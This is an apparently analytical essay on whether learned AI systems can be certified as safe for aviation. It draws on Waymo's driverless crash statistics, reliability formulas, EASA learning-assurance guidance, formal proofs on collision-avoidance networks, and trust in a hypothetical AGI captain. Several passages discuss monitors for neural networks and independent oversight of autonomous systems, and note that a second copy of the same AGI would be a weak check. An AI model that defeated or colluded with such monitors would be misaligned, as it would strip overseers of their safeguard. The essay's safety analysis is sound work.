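For a car, let p be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and let the goal be a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1. Driving 69 million miles without a death multiplies those odds by about 2.1, giving 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. This distance is a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock required. But an assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, so this method can also be stricter than theirs.

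Even with this saving, the aviation figure is impractical. With the same 90% confidence and a goal a hundred times stricter than the catastrophic limit, the formula still requires about 755 million hours. Joby's 800 hours would improve the odds by less than one part in a million. In a reply that Jones quotes, Lorenzo Strigini says that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence people can justify beforehand.

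A developer's track record is a weak source for that earlier confidence. If all ten of a company's previous products achieved the required failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer who starts from ignorance gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too. That is close to the 90% in the example, but hardly any company has ten products with enough service to show that they achieved the rate.

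Operators can expand deployment in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small fleet operates first and each safe period justifies a somewhat larger exposure. The early passengers still take a risk that nobody can measure well, but there are few of them.

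### Hours that count for less

All of these formulas assume that the hours are representative and the system stays the same. The first assumption is harder to justify for simulation. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. That would have exceeded Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion if simulated miles were as good as real ones.

Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made enormous simulated tests possible. The doubt is now about whether the simulator matches reality and whether the program that checks the results judges them correctly. If 1% of a system's dangerous failures come from conditions the simulator cannot reproduce, no amount of simulation will provide information about them. Automatic landing largely avoids this problem because engineers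 can check the simulation against real landings. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX, however, left out alarms that the pilots later faced. Cummings's lecture slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, call for "drawing a line for simulation validation".

Hours of real operation can also be too similar. A thousand hours on one route in good weather may test the same few situations repeatedly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to cases where assessors doubt that one mile is independent of the next.

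A software update casts doubt on the second assumption, because the old record belongs to a program that is no longer in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited harm. Operation alone can show whether a fix did harm only if the count of miles or hours starts again from zero. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles a new version of a car's software would need if the old version had completed the 69 million miles in the example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original requirement because the assessor no longer has direct confidence in the new version's design, only a weaker belief that the update did no harm.

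New surroundings have a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Although the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 safe winter scenarios provide only as much evidence as about 120 safe summer ones. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving hardly helps, because the remaining doubt is about whether the two seasons are comparable.

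Records can also mislead by omitting detail. Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If the log records only that the monitor failed, not how, an assessor who tries to be cautious can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Even with a full log, when the monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

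### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. This is the largest public record of a learned system driving by itself. The table compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the company's published rates, and the intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human rate.

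| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or a death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The table includes crashes that other people caused. Crashes injuring pedestrians were down 93%, those injuring cyclists 86%, and those injuring motorcyclists 82%.

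Comparing Waymo's cars with a national average for human drivers would be misleading, because humans' rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high on the San Francisco streets Waymo uses as on those it uses in Phoenix. Waymo instead uses police records from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

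The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so beating it shows an improvement on present traffic but not on a sober professional. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addressed this in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body funded by insurers, made its own judgment of which crashes police would have recorded. It counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles and published its conclusion as *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

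Waymo's record supports a strong claim about injuries but cannot yet show directly that its cars prevent deaths. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries because it does not yet have enough miles to compare them separately. Even if none of the three crashes in that category had been fatal, applying the rule of three to 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. But at least one driverless Waymo has been in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

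Waymo has also recalled its software several times, which for these cars means installing a new version. One recall came after two Waymos hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix in December 2023. Every car in a fleet can share a software fault, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 cars because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district had counted about 20 cases, some after an earlier update meant to fix the problem. Two federal agencies opened investigations.

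In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica. According to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), the company said the car had braked from about 17 to 6 miles per hour, and the child reported minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board was investigating that case too.

### What the averages can hide

Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that mileage can show whether the cars are safe. Koopman (2025) writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every change in the surroundings and every software update, which can come weekly, may invalidate earlier experience. Companies also have an incentive to choose a baseline that makes their cars look safer, and a good average can hide higher risk for particular groups or in particular situations.

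In response to the first point, Waymo says researchers commonly pool data from different versions of a safety technology, because dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each. It also assesses every release separately before using it. The pooled record is therefore good evidence about the company's software development process, but weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

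Koopman's objection is weak for injuries but very strong for deaths. Human drivers in these areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. At those rates, about two million miles would usually be enough to show that a new version has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and the fleet drives millions of miles a week. For deaths, each version would need hundreds of millions of miles and would be obsolete before it had driven them.

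Waymo's baseline is fairly sound, since the company counts every crash regardless of fault and adjusts for location. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The concern about hidden risks is harder to answer. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists suggest that the cars have not simply shifted danger from passengers to people outside. But crash counts hardly reflect the school-bus violations, which parents in Austin would reasonably care about.

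Cummings objects to the word "self-driving". In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she says all such cars have remote operators "babysitting them", and she cites the San Francisco power cut. Waymo says that remote staff only give the car information in unusual situations, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice. On either account, the crash record covers the cars and the staff together, so it doesn't show how the same software would perform without the staff.

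Her concern about phantom braking is easier to compare with the data. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and the reduction for these is only 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. Cars that sometimes brake without good reason would produce this pattern, but so would a careful driver among impatient ones. In either case, the table already includes the resulting injuries, and there are still about half as many as with human drivers.

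### From city streets to the air

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a learned system without general intelligence can, with some remote help, do a long, varied and safety-critical job better than the average person. This finding applies to aviation too, and it weakens the idea that learned perception is too erratic for any such role. However, Waymo's specific numbers don't transfer well to aviation.

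At 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours, less than 0.4% of the three billion needed to demonstrate the catastrophic limit. But that limit applies to a single failure condition, so the overall record of human crews is a fairer comparison. Showing with 95% confidence that a pilotless airliner was no worse than today's 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights would take 15 million flights without a fatal accident. A hundred aircraft each making four flights a day would need about a century. Airline flying today is roughly 65 times safer than driving per mile but only about three times safer per hour of vehicle operation, though one airliner accident can kill hundreds of people.

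Waymo also has data on many minor crashes. In 41% of its vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Injuries are more common than deaths, so their rate can be measured much sooner. Aircraft collisions are rarely minor, so an airline would have to rely on warning signs such as unstable approaches or takeovers by a safety pilot. These help find faults, but Zhao and colleagues argue that extrapolating a falling trend in takeovers is not a sound basis for a safety claim.

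A self-driving car can also stop when its software can't work out what to do, and a needless stop doesn't add to the crash count unless something hits the car. Part of Waymo's safety record therefore depends on being able to stop, which an aircraft can't do in flight.

The safety record of smaller aircraft is a more realistic target. In the United States, private and other non-airline flying has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, so 300,000 hours without a fatal accident would be enough to show that an automated aircraft was no worse. A hundred cargo aircraft could fly that many hours in a year, over thinly populated country and with nobody aboard. Private flying includes many inexperienced pilots, so a regulator would probably want to compare the aircraft with professional cargo crews, whose better record would take longer to match.

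## Evidence from how a learned system was built and checked

An automated cargo fleet can build a safety record only after a regulator lets it fly, so the first approval has to depend largely on how engineers designed and checked the system.

### Tracing code to requirements

Under the DO-178C software standard, engineers break down what the aircraft needs into increasingly detailed requirements. For an autopilot, one requirement might be to hold the selected altitude to within 50 feet. More detailed requirements then specify how the software reads the altimeter, calculates the error and responds if the reading is missing. Programmers write code for each of these, and testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code. Engineers must be able to trace every requirement to code and tests, and every line of code back to a requirement. They have to remove or justify any line they can't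 trace, because it might do something nobody intended.

The amount of work required depends on how much harm a failure could do. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic (Level A) and 26 for software whose failure would be minor (Level D). Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that this extra rigour takes the place of a failure probability.

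Tracing code to its requirements shows that the software does what was specified, but not whether the requirements are right. For example, MCAS, the software behind the 737 MAX crashes, did what Boeing had specified.

Most of this process is too easy for a neural network to pass. The code that runs a network is a short set of loops that multiply and add. Engineers can trace it to requirements, and a single test image will exercise almost all of it. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, which nobody can trace to requirements. The runway finder that Valentin and colleagues trained is built on a public vision model with about 21 million weights. Regulators therefore have to assess the training data and validation methods as well as the software, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* points out.

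### Learning assurance for a runway finder

EASA replaces tracing with learning assurance, a documented process meant to show that a machine-learned component meets its requirements. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft guidance, learning assurance adds a second V to make a W. One half covers the data and training, and the other the software installed on the aircraft.

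A good example is a camera system that finds the runway. EASA worked through one with the Swiss company Daedalean in its 2024 guidance. Valentin and colleagues have published detailed results for their own, although it is a research network and nobody has submitted it for approval.

Engineers begin by defining the operating domain: the distances and angles of approach, the light, the weather, the runway markings, the camera and perhaps the dirt on its lens. EASA uses this description as a substitute for tracing each output to a particular rule, which nobody can do for a learned system. Engineers can instead show that the output came from an input within the declared conditions. Writing the description also exposes gaps in the task. Airports with parallel runways supply about 64% of the images that Valentin and colleagues used, and nobody can tell from a picture of two runways which one the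 pilot wants. They marked the intended runway by painting a small coloured square in the corner of the image, red for left, blue for right and green for centre. They also assumed that another program had already cropped the picture around the runway, and an approval would have to cover that program too.

Next, engineers have to show that the data cover the domain. Ten distances, five sideways positions, five heights, six kinds of light, five kinds of weather and four runway surfaces make 30,000 combinations, so even the 47,472 test images in this study would average fewer than two per combination. The images came from two simulators and two collections of satellite pictures, and none came from a camera on an aircraft. If they all show clear skies, a million more from the same sources won't show how the network performs in haze.

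Engineers then train the network and measure how well it generalises to images it did not see in training. Valentin and colleagues compared a network that started from the public vision model with one that started from random weights.

| Starting point | Average error, training images | Average error, test images | Median error, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public vision model | 1.6 pixels | 4.4 pixels | 1.9 pixels |
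| Random weights | 1.7 pixels | 7.4 pixels | 3.2 pixels |

The two networks perform almost equally well on the training images and differ clearly only on the test images. Errors above two pixels can shift the aircraft's calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path. Valentin and colleagues consider the better network's median error of 1.9 pixels typically acceptable. Its average error is more than twice as high because it does very badly on some images, such as those in which something hides much of the runway, and a safety assessor would care most about those images.

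To verify a learned system, engineers check more than its average score. They blur and darken the images and look for combinations of conditions in which errors cluster. EASA (2026) advises regulators to ask whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases as well as normal ones, and how it connects to the safety assessment of the whole aircraft.

The network on the aircraft must also be the one that passed the tests. Developers usually train on large computers, and a flight computer may store the weights less precisely to save memory and time. The images in this study are 224 pixels wide, so rounding that moved a corner by 1% of the width would exceed the two-pixel margin. Engineers can check for such errors by running the same images through both versions and comparing the outputs.

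Finally, the system needs monitoring in service. A monitor can reject a bad input, such as an image that is too dark, or a bad output, such as four corners that no real runway could produce from that angle. EASA also wants the system to monitor its internal picture of the situation, which is much harder. Over the longer term, operators have to notice when conditions no longer match the training data, as might happen if airports adopted a new kind of runway lighting.

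The weakest point in this process is the list of conditions at the start. If nobody thinks of wet tarmac reflecting a low sun, nobody collects images of it or tests for it, and the input monitor may accept it. According to mefby, EASA acknowledges that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within known bounds.

### From errors per image to failures per flight

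An error rate per image has to be converted into a failure rate for the aircraft. Pai does this for a system that watches for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the pilots if they are about to pass one. Pilots also look for the signs themselves, so losing the alert would be a minor failure, with a limit of one in a thousand flight hours. An analysis of everything that could cause the loss allows the network to contribute at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so the network's probability of missing each one may be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴.

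At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. The camera has to pick up the sign from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect it. The network processes 12 images in that time, and the system raises the alert if the network detects a sign in enough of them.

Suppose the system requires six detections out of 12, and the network misses the sign in a fraction q of images. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance of missing the sign altogether would be:

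P = Σ C(12, i) × (1 − q)ⁱ × q¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to 5

With q at 12%, P is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which meets the target. A network that misses about one image in eight would therefore be good enough, so the requirement on a component can be much looser than the requirement on the system. Lowering the threshold to three detections would let the network miss 30% of images, but it would make false alerts more common. If the network wrongly detected a sign in 1% of images, the system would raise a false alert in about one in 5,000 sequences, compared with about one in a billion at a threshold of six.

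These numbers are unrealistically good because the formula assumes that consecutive images are independent, and they are not. By the same formula, a network that missed one image in 50 would miss fewer than one sign in a billion, which is not credible. If snow covers one sign in a thousand and the network misses those signs in all 12 images, the failure rate is at least 10⁻³, five times the target, however well the network does on the other signs.

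Pai also explains what a failure probability means for a frozen network, whose answers are fixed. The chance lies in which inputs arrive:

Pr(failure) = Σ Pr(x), summed over every input x that the network gets wrong

The failure rate can therefore change while the network stays the same. A network that fails on half of all snowy images and on one in a thousand others would fail 0.6% of the time where 1% of images are snowy, but 15% of the time at an airport where 30% are snowy. Pai expects regulators to require both a rigorous process and a numerical target for learned components, although conventional software needs only the rigorous process.

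### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

Engineers can check some small neural networks more thoroughly than sampling allows. ACAS Xu is the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Researchers compressed the table of advice from an early prototype into 45 neural networks. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

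In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a method for proving statements about such networks. Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit either passes its input through (on) or outputs zero (off). Once you fix which units are on, the network is a linear formula, and standard algebra can determine whether any input makes the statement false. There are about 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns, too many to check separately, so Reluplex fixes a unit as on or off only when the answer depends on it.

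The proofs cover every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody tested. Katz and colleagues proved for most of the networks that if another aircraft is straight ahead at certain distances and approaching, the network never prefers "no turn". When a statement is false, the method finds an input for which it fails. One false statement was that a drone already advised to turn gently left should either continue or stop turning if the other aircraft is at a very different height.

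Those proofs concern single pieces of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a whole series. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed complete encounters in 2022. They made generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and another aircraft that only flies straight, and still found encounters in which the compressed prototype's advice led to a collision. This was a research prototype, not the equipment that drones carry, but it shows that networks can satisfy many proved statements and still be unsafe if those statements don't cover the whole job.

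Proofs also get harder as networks grow, and Katz and colleagues showed that the time needed can rise exponentially with the number of units. Later methods are much faster, but a vision network has far more units than these. The runway finder has a more basic problem, because nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels count as a runway. Engineers can prove that small changes to the pixels of one image won't move the corners by more than a stated amount, but that proof doesn't cover the next image. The method favours narrow systems because a proof can cover five measurements but not everything a captain might face.

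### Inside the landing network

Valentin and colleagues also looked for evidence beyond test scores. A network can score well by exploiting accidental features of the images, such as the colours of a particular simulator, so they wanted to know whether theirs relied on the runway.

The network divides each image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, none of which means anything to a person on its own. The researchers assumed that each description is a sum of a few recognisable patterns, and used an algorithm to find 512 patterns that could reproduce most of the information in a patch when combined eight at a time. They then compared how often each pattern appeared in the four sources of images. Runway edges should appear about equally often in all four, while a simulator's textures should appear mostly in one. They labelled the half of the patterns whose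 frequency varied least between sources "content" and the other half "style".

The network's final step put 82% of its weight on content. The researchers saw runway markings, edges of tarmac and horizons in the patches where sample content patterns were strongest. Unlike a list of weights, pictures like these could be inspected directly by a certification reviewer.

However, the network trained from random weights put 80% of its weight on content, almost the same share, and its average test error was far larger. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish the good network from the poor one. It would also label a clear sky as content if all four sources had clear skies. The researchers measured only how strongly the network weights each pattern. Removing a pattern and checking how the network's answer changes would give better evidence of cause and effect.

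They also used the patterns to build a monitor for the network's internal representation. It looks for a small set of patterns, 34 in a typical version, and rejects the network's answer if too few are present. Given one image with a runway and one without, the monitor scores the one with the runway higher 96% of the time. That is promising for such a simple method, but a monitor guarding against a catastrophic error may need to miss fewer than one in a million. The test was also fairly easy, because the images counted as having no runway showed none of its four corners. It is harder to tell whether the network has correctly located the corners of a runway half hidden by fog.

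### Putting the evidence into a safety case

No single piece of this evidence would justify approval, so engineers combine the pieces in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the runway finder might rest on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The declared conditions match real approaches | Flight records, airport surveys | A condition that nobody listed |
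| The network rarely misplaces a corner in those conditions | New test images, test flights | A flaw that all the images share |
| The installed network is the one that passed | Comparison of the two versions' answers | Rounding on the flight computer |
| A misplaced corner does not reach the controls | Monitor, radio beams | One cause that disables both checks |

The last column is the most important because a safety case can easily end up confirming what the people writing it already believe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for it, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that they had missed the fire hazard and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined their work. The Nimrod was a conventional aircraft that had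 been flying for decades. Reviewers have less experience of what to look for in a learned component, so they have even more reason to search for counter-evidence.

### Black boxes and the pilots who use them

European pilots' representatives object to putting black boxes in the cockpit, meaning systems whose answers nobody can explain. The objection is strongest when a crew must decide whether to believe the system. If a display shows the runway somewhere the pilot doesn't expect it, the pilot can't tell from a confidence figure alone whether the display is wrong or they are.

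Engineers reply that they can assure a component without being able to explain each of its answers. Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's chief executive, told Scerri in a 2025 interview for the magazine *Vertical* that how to certify such tools had been "the big unsolved debate in aviation", and that Daedalean had now developed a method with EASA and the FAA. Engineers can also point out that nobody can trace a pilot's decisions to individual brain cells, and that airlines rely on training, tests and a second pilot.

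EASA's draft guidance takes a middle position by asking for different explanations for different people. Pilots should get the information they need when they need it, while engineers and accident investigators get the technical detail. A frozen network has an advantage over a person here, because investigators can feed it the recorded images and watch it repeat its mistake. Replaying the mistake doesn't reveal which other images would cause it, so the pilots are right on that point. Their objection is a good reason to keep an independent check on the network, but it doesn't apply to a learned component whose every output a simpler system can verify.

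### The rules in late 2026

Learning assurance is not yet a settled legal requirement anywhere. The main documents are at different stages.

| Document | Issued by | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special condition on machine learning | EASA | April 2022 | Final, for individual projects |
| AI roadmap | FAA | July 2024 | A plan, not a rule |
| First proposed AI rules | EASA | November 2025 | Comments closed in March 2026, replies pending in September |
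| Concept paper, third issue | EASA | June 2026 | Draft, comments closed in August |
| Standard for learned systems (ARP6983/ED-324) | SAE and EUROCAE | Due at the end of 2026 | In preparation |
| Second proposed AI rules | EASA | Planned for 2026 | Still to come in September |

A special condition sets requirements for technology that the ordinary rules don't cover. EASA issued one in 2022, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, and has since used special conditions to apply its guidance to real certification projects. EASA's first proposed rules respond to the European Union's AI Act and cover systems that assist people or work with them. EASA expects these rules to maintain the current level of safety. Its second proposal is to adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation. A joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE, an American and a European industry standards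 body, is meant to give manufacturers a common process.

The June draft would also let EASA require one level less of assurance for a system that prevents enough accidents to clearly make flying safer overall, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. That would help equipment such as a traffic detector, which helps the lone pilot of a small aircraft watch for other aircraft.

Daedalean's traffic detector, which used cameras to spot other aircraft, was expected to be the first learned system to complete the process. AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025) reported in June that the company had finished two of four audits and expected approval by the end of the year. It was seeking Level C, which is for software whose failure could have major but not catastrophic effects. In October 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no safety-critical AI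 had yet been certified for civil aviation. The defence company Destinus then bought Daedalean, and ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026) quotes its chief executive on plans for interceptors, cruise missiles and drones as well as civil aircraft.

As of late 2026, no regulator appears to have approved a learned, safety-critical airborne system. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* had suggested that the first might be a system that warns of runway overruns, and EASA approved such a system for Embraer's E2 airliner in July 2026. But AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) says only that it uses "predictive algorithms", which could be ordinary calculations of speed and braking distance. Learning assurance is therefore a detailed and plausible method that still lacks a completed example. EASA's 2024 guidance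 notes that some applicants are returning to systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge because aviation's safety standards are difficult to meet.

### General intelligence and language models in the rules

None of these rules or drafts requires general intelligence. The June draft covers narrow AI, and mefby quotes it as stating that AGI "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". This is because learning assurance starts with a list of conditions and a task, and an AGI can by definition do tasks that its makers did not list.

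This is strong evidence that regulators don't accept the broad reading of the claim. It also bears on the captain reading, because the draft treats even systems with full authority and no human involvement as narrow. For the most autonomous of these, it proposes an independent oversight system to monitor them in place of a person. But describing such systems in a draft is far short of approving an airliner without pilots, and regulators could still find that nobody can produce the required evidence.

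EASA has gradually brought language models into the rules. In 2024 it planned to treat them as "hybrid AI", a mixture of learning and explicit reasoning, but left them out of that year's guidance. The November 2025 proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative models for later, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The June 2026 draft covers language models and would make it possible to use ready-made ones, but strictly limits how critical their role can be.

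Each step that works for a runway finder is harder for a language model. A pilot could ask it about anything, so its operating domain has no clear edge. A manufacturer that buys a model usually can't inspect all of its training text, let alone show that the text covers the job. The steps become manageable if engineers narrow the task, for example to turning controllers' instructions into commands, as Merlin's system does. They can then test the model on recorded radio calls with known answers.

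Language models may also help develop aircraft software without flying the aircraft. EASA told regulators in September 2026 that a software tool may need no approval of its own if people or other tools fully and independently check its output. A language model could therefore draft autopilot code, provided that engineers verified every line against its requirement, as they must under DO-178C.

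## Would general intelligence be enough to earn trust?

EASA's draft guidance puts AGI outside what regulators can certify today, but it leaves open whether an AGI would deserve approval. Airlines and regulators accept captains for several reasons, most of which have little to do with intelligence. This weakens the argument that an AGI would deserve approval because a system that matched people at every cognitive task would have whatever a captain has.

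### Relying on a thing and trusting a person

Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed if it doesn't ring, but a friend who promised to wake them and didn't bother has betrayed them. The philosopher Annette Baier used this difference between disappointment and betrayal to separate reliance from trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else, but they disagree about the extra part, which might be goodwill, a moral commitment or an interest in keeping up the relationship. A passenger who trusts a captain in this fuller sense expects the captain to fly skillfully, care whether everyone arrives and answer for it if they don't.

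Accepting a machine for a stated role because of evidence about how it behaves in that role is closer to reliance than to trust, and for an autopilot that is enough. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic equipment, Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers. They add that people may attribute motives to a machine anyway, especially if it talks. An AGI that spoke like an experienced captain could therefore win people's trust before anyone knew how well it flew.

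*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) ties trust in an AI system to a "contract", a stated thing the system is supposed to do. Trust is warranted if it is caused by the system's ability to keep the contract. In principle, a researcher could check this by making the system worse and measuring whether users' trust falls. If it doesn't, the trust came from something else, such as a polished display. "It has general intelligence" is not a contract in this sense, because it specifies neither a task nor an acceptable failure rate.

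Lee and See likewise want trust to match what the equipment can do, for each function and at each moment. People often trust equipment too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Being suspicious of automation doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low.

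### Why a licence is enough for a person

In the United States, a pilot normally needs 1,500 flight hours to work for an airline. By the rule of three, 1,500 hours without a fatal accident show only, with 95% confidence, that the pilot's fatal accident rate is below about one in 500 hours. No airline would accept an unfamiliar flight computer on that evidence. Work by Jacovi and colleagues helps explain why airlines treat pilots differently. They argue that trust based on exams or a track record is really trust in the evaluation method, as when patients trust a doctor who graduated from a demanding medical school.

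Testing works for pilots partly because examiners know how human skill generalises. Hundreds of thousands of people have passed similar tests, and airlines' accident records show how safely they went on to fly. A candidate who lands well in a crosswind and deals calmly with a simulated engine fire can almost certainly also recognise a flooded runway, even if nobody has tested that, because these abilities tend to occur together in people. The test therefore only has to show that the candidate is similar to earlier pilots, whose record supplies the rest of the evidence.

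Examiners could not assume that the first AGI's abilities go together as a person's do. Today's general models can do one task perfectly and fail at another that an examiner would expect the same person to manage. In the humanoid robot test, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra used an abacus perfectly but could not get laundry into a washing machine. An AGI would by definition have fewer gaps, but it could still excel at the tasks in the exam and fail once in a thousand attempts at one that seems easier.

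If engineers froze an AGI, every copy would be the same, so they could test it for far longer than any pilot's career and apply the results to each new copy. That would be an advantage over a human candidate, but any fault the engineers missed would also be in every cockpit.

Pilots also share the risk, since a captain who runs out of fuel may die with the passengers. An AGI would have no comparable stake if copies of it survived the crash. But shared risk can't be essential to trust, because passengers already depend on air traffic controllers, who are safely on the ground.

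People also accept pilots because a colleague checks their work and because they are accountable for it. Similarly, Lee and See say that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, not because they know the individual. Regulators could build similar institutions around either an AGI or a narrow system, so these reasons don't favour general intelligence.

### One collapse in a million hours

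Aviation doctors have quantified how much a second pilot adds to safety. Slides from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, use a target of no more than one fatal accident in ten million flight hours from all causes. Any one contributor, such as the pilots, should account for no more than a tenth of that, and pilots' medical problems for no more than a tenth of the pilots' share. The limit for medical problems is therefore one fatal accident in a billion hours, the same as the limit for a catastrophic equipment failure.

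A pilot's collapse should cause a crash only if it happens at a critical moment and the other pilot fails to take over. The original calculation assumed that take-off and landing make up a tenth of a one-hour flight, and that the second pilot fails to take over one time in a hundred. If each pilot collapses once in a million hours, the rate of fatal accidents is:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

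A year has 8,760 hours, so one collapse in a million hours is a risk of roughly 1% a year. Under the resulting "1% rule", a pilot with a higher risk is unfit to fly professionally.

Pilots' actual collapses have stayed within that limit. An FAA study of US airline pilots found 39 incapacitations and 11 lesser impairments over six years, about one event per 1.7 million flight hours. They affected 47 flights and led to two nonfatal accidents. This record is reassuring, but 47 flights are far too few to confirm that only one collapse in a thousand would kill anyone.

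So regulators accept a risk of pilot collapse a thousand times higher than the one-in-a-billion standard, and depend on the second pilot to make up most of the difference. If the same person flew alone in an aircraft without an emergency landing system, a collapse at any point in the flight would probably be fatal, and the risk would be a thousand times what the standard allows.

An AGI that replaced a captain would also need this kind of check. A second copy of the same AGI would be a poor choice because it would probably misjudge the same situations. A simpler monitor with a different design might do better, even if it understood far less about flying.

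### Germanwings Flight 9525

A second pilot can take over if a colleague has a heart attack, but is a poor safeguard against a colleague who means harm. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people aboard. According to the final report by the French accident investigator BEA, *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the captain left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest possible setting.

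The aircraft descended for about ten minutes. The co-pilot raised the speed several times, kept the door locked and did not answer controllers or the people knocking and then pounding on the door. A ground-proximity warning sounded for the last 25 seconds. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone aboard.

The co-pilot had 919 flight hours, a current qualification for the A320 and a valid medical certificate. Doctors had treated him for severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his certificate would have become invalid if the depression returned. In December 2014 he began to show symptoms that could be consistent with a psychotic depressive episode. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. Neither he nor his doctors told the authorities or the airline. The BEA concluded that the system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses,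 although they could lose their careers and incomes by doing so. It also found that German rules were unclear about when doctors should break confidentiality to protect the public.

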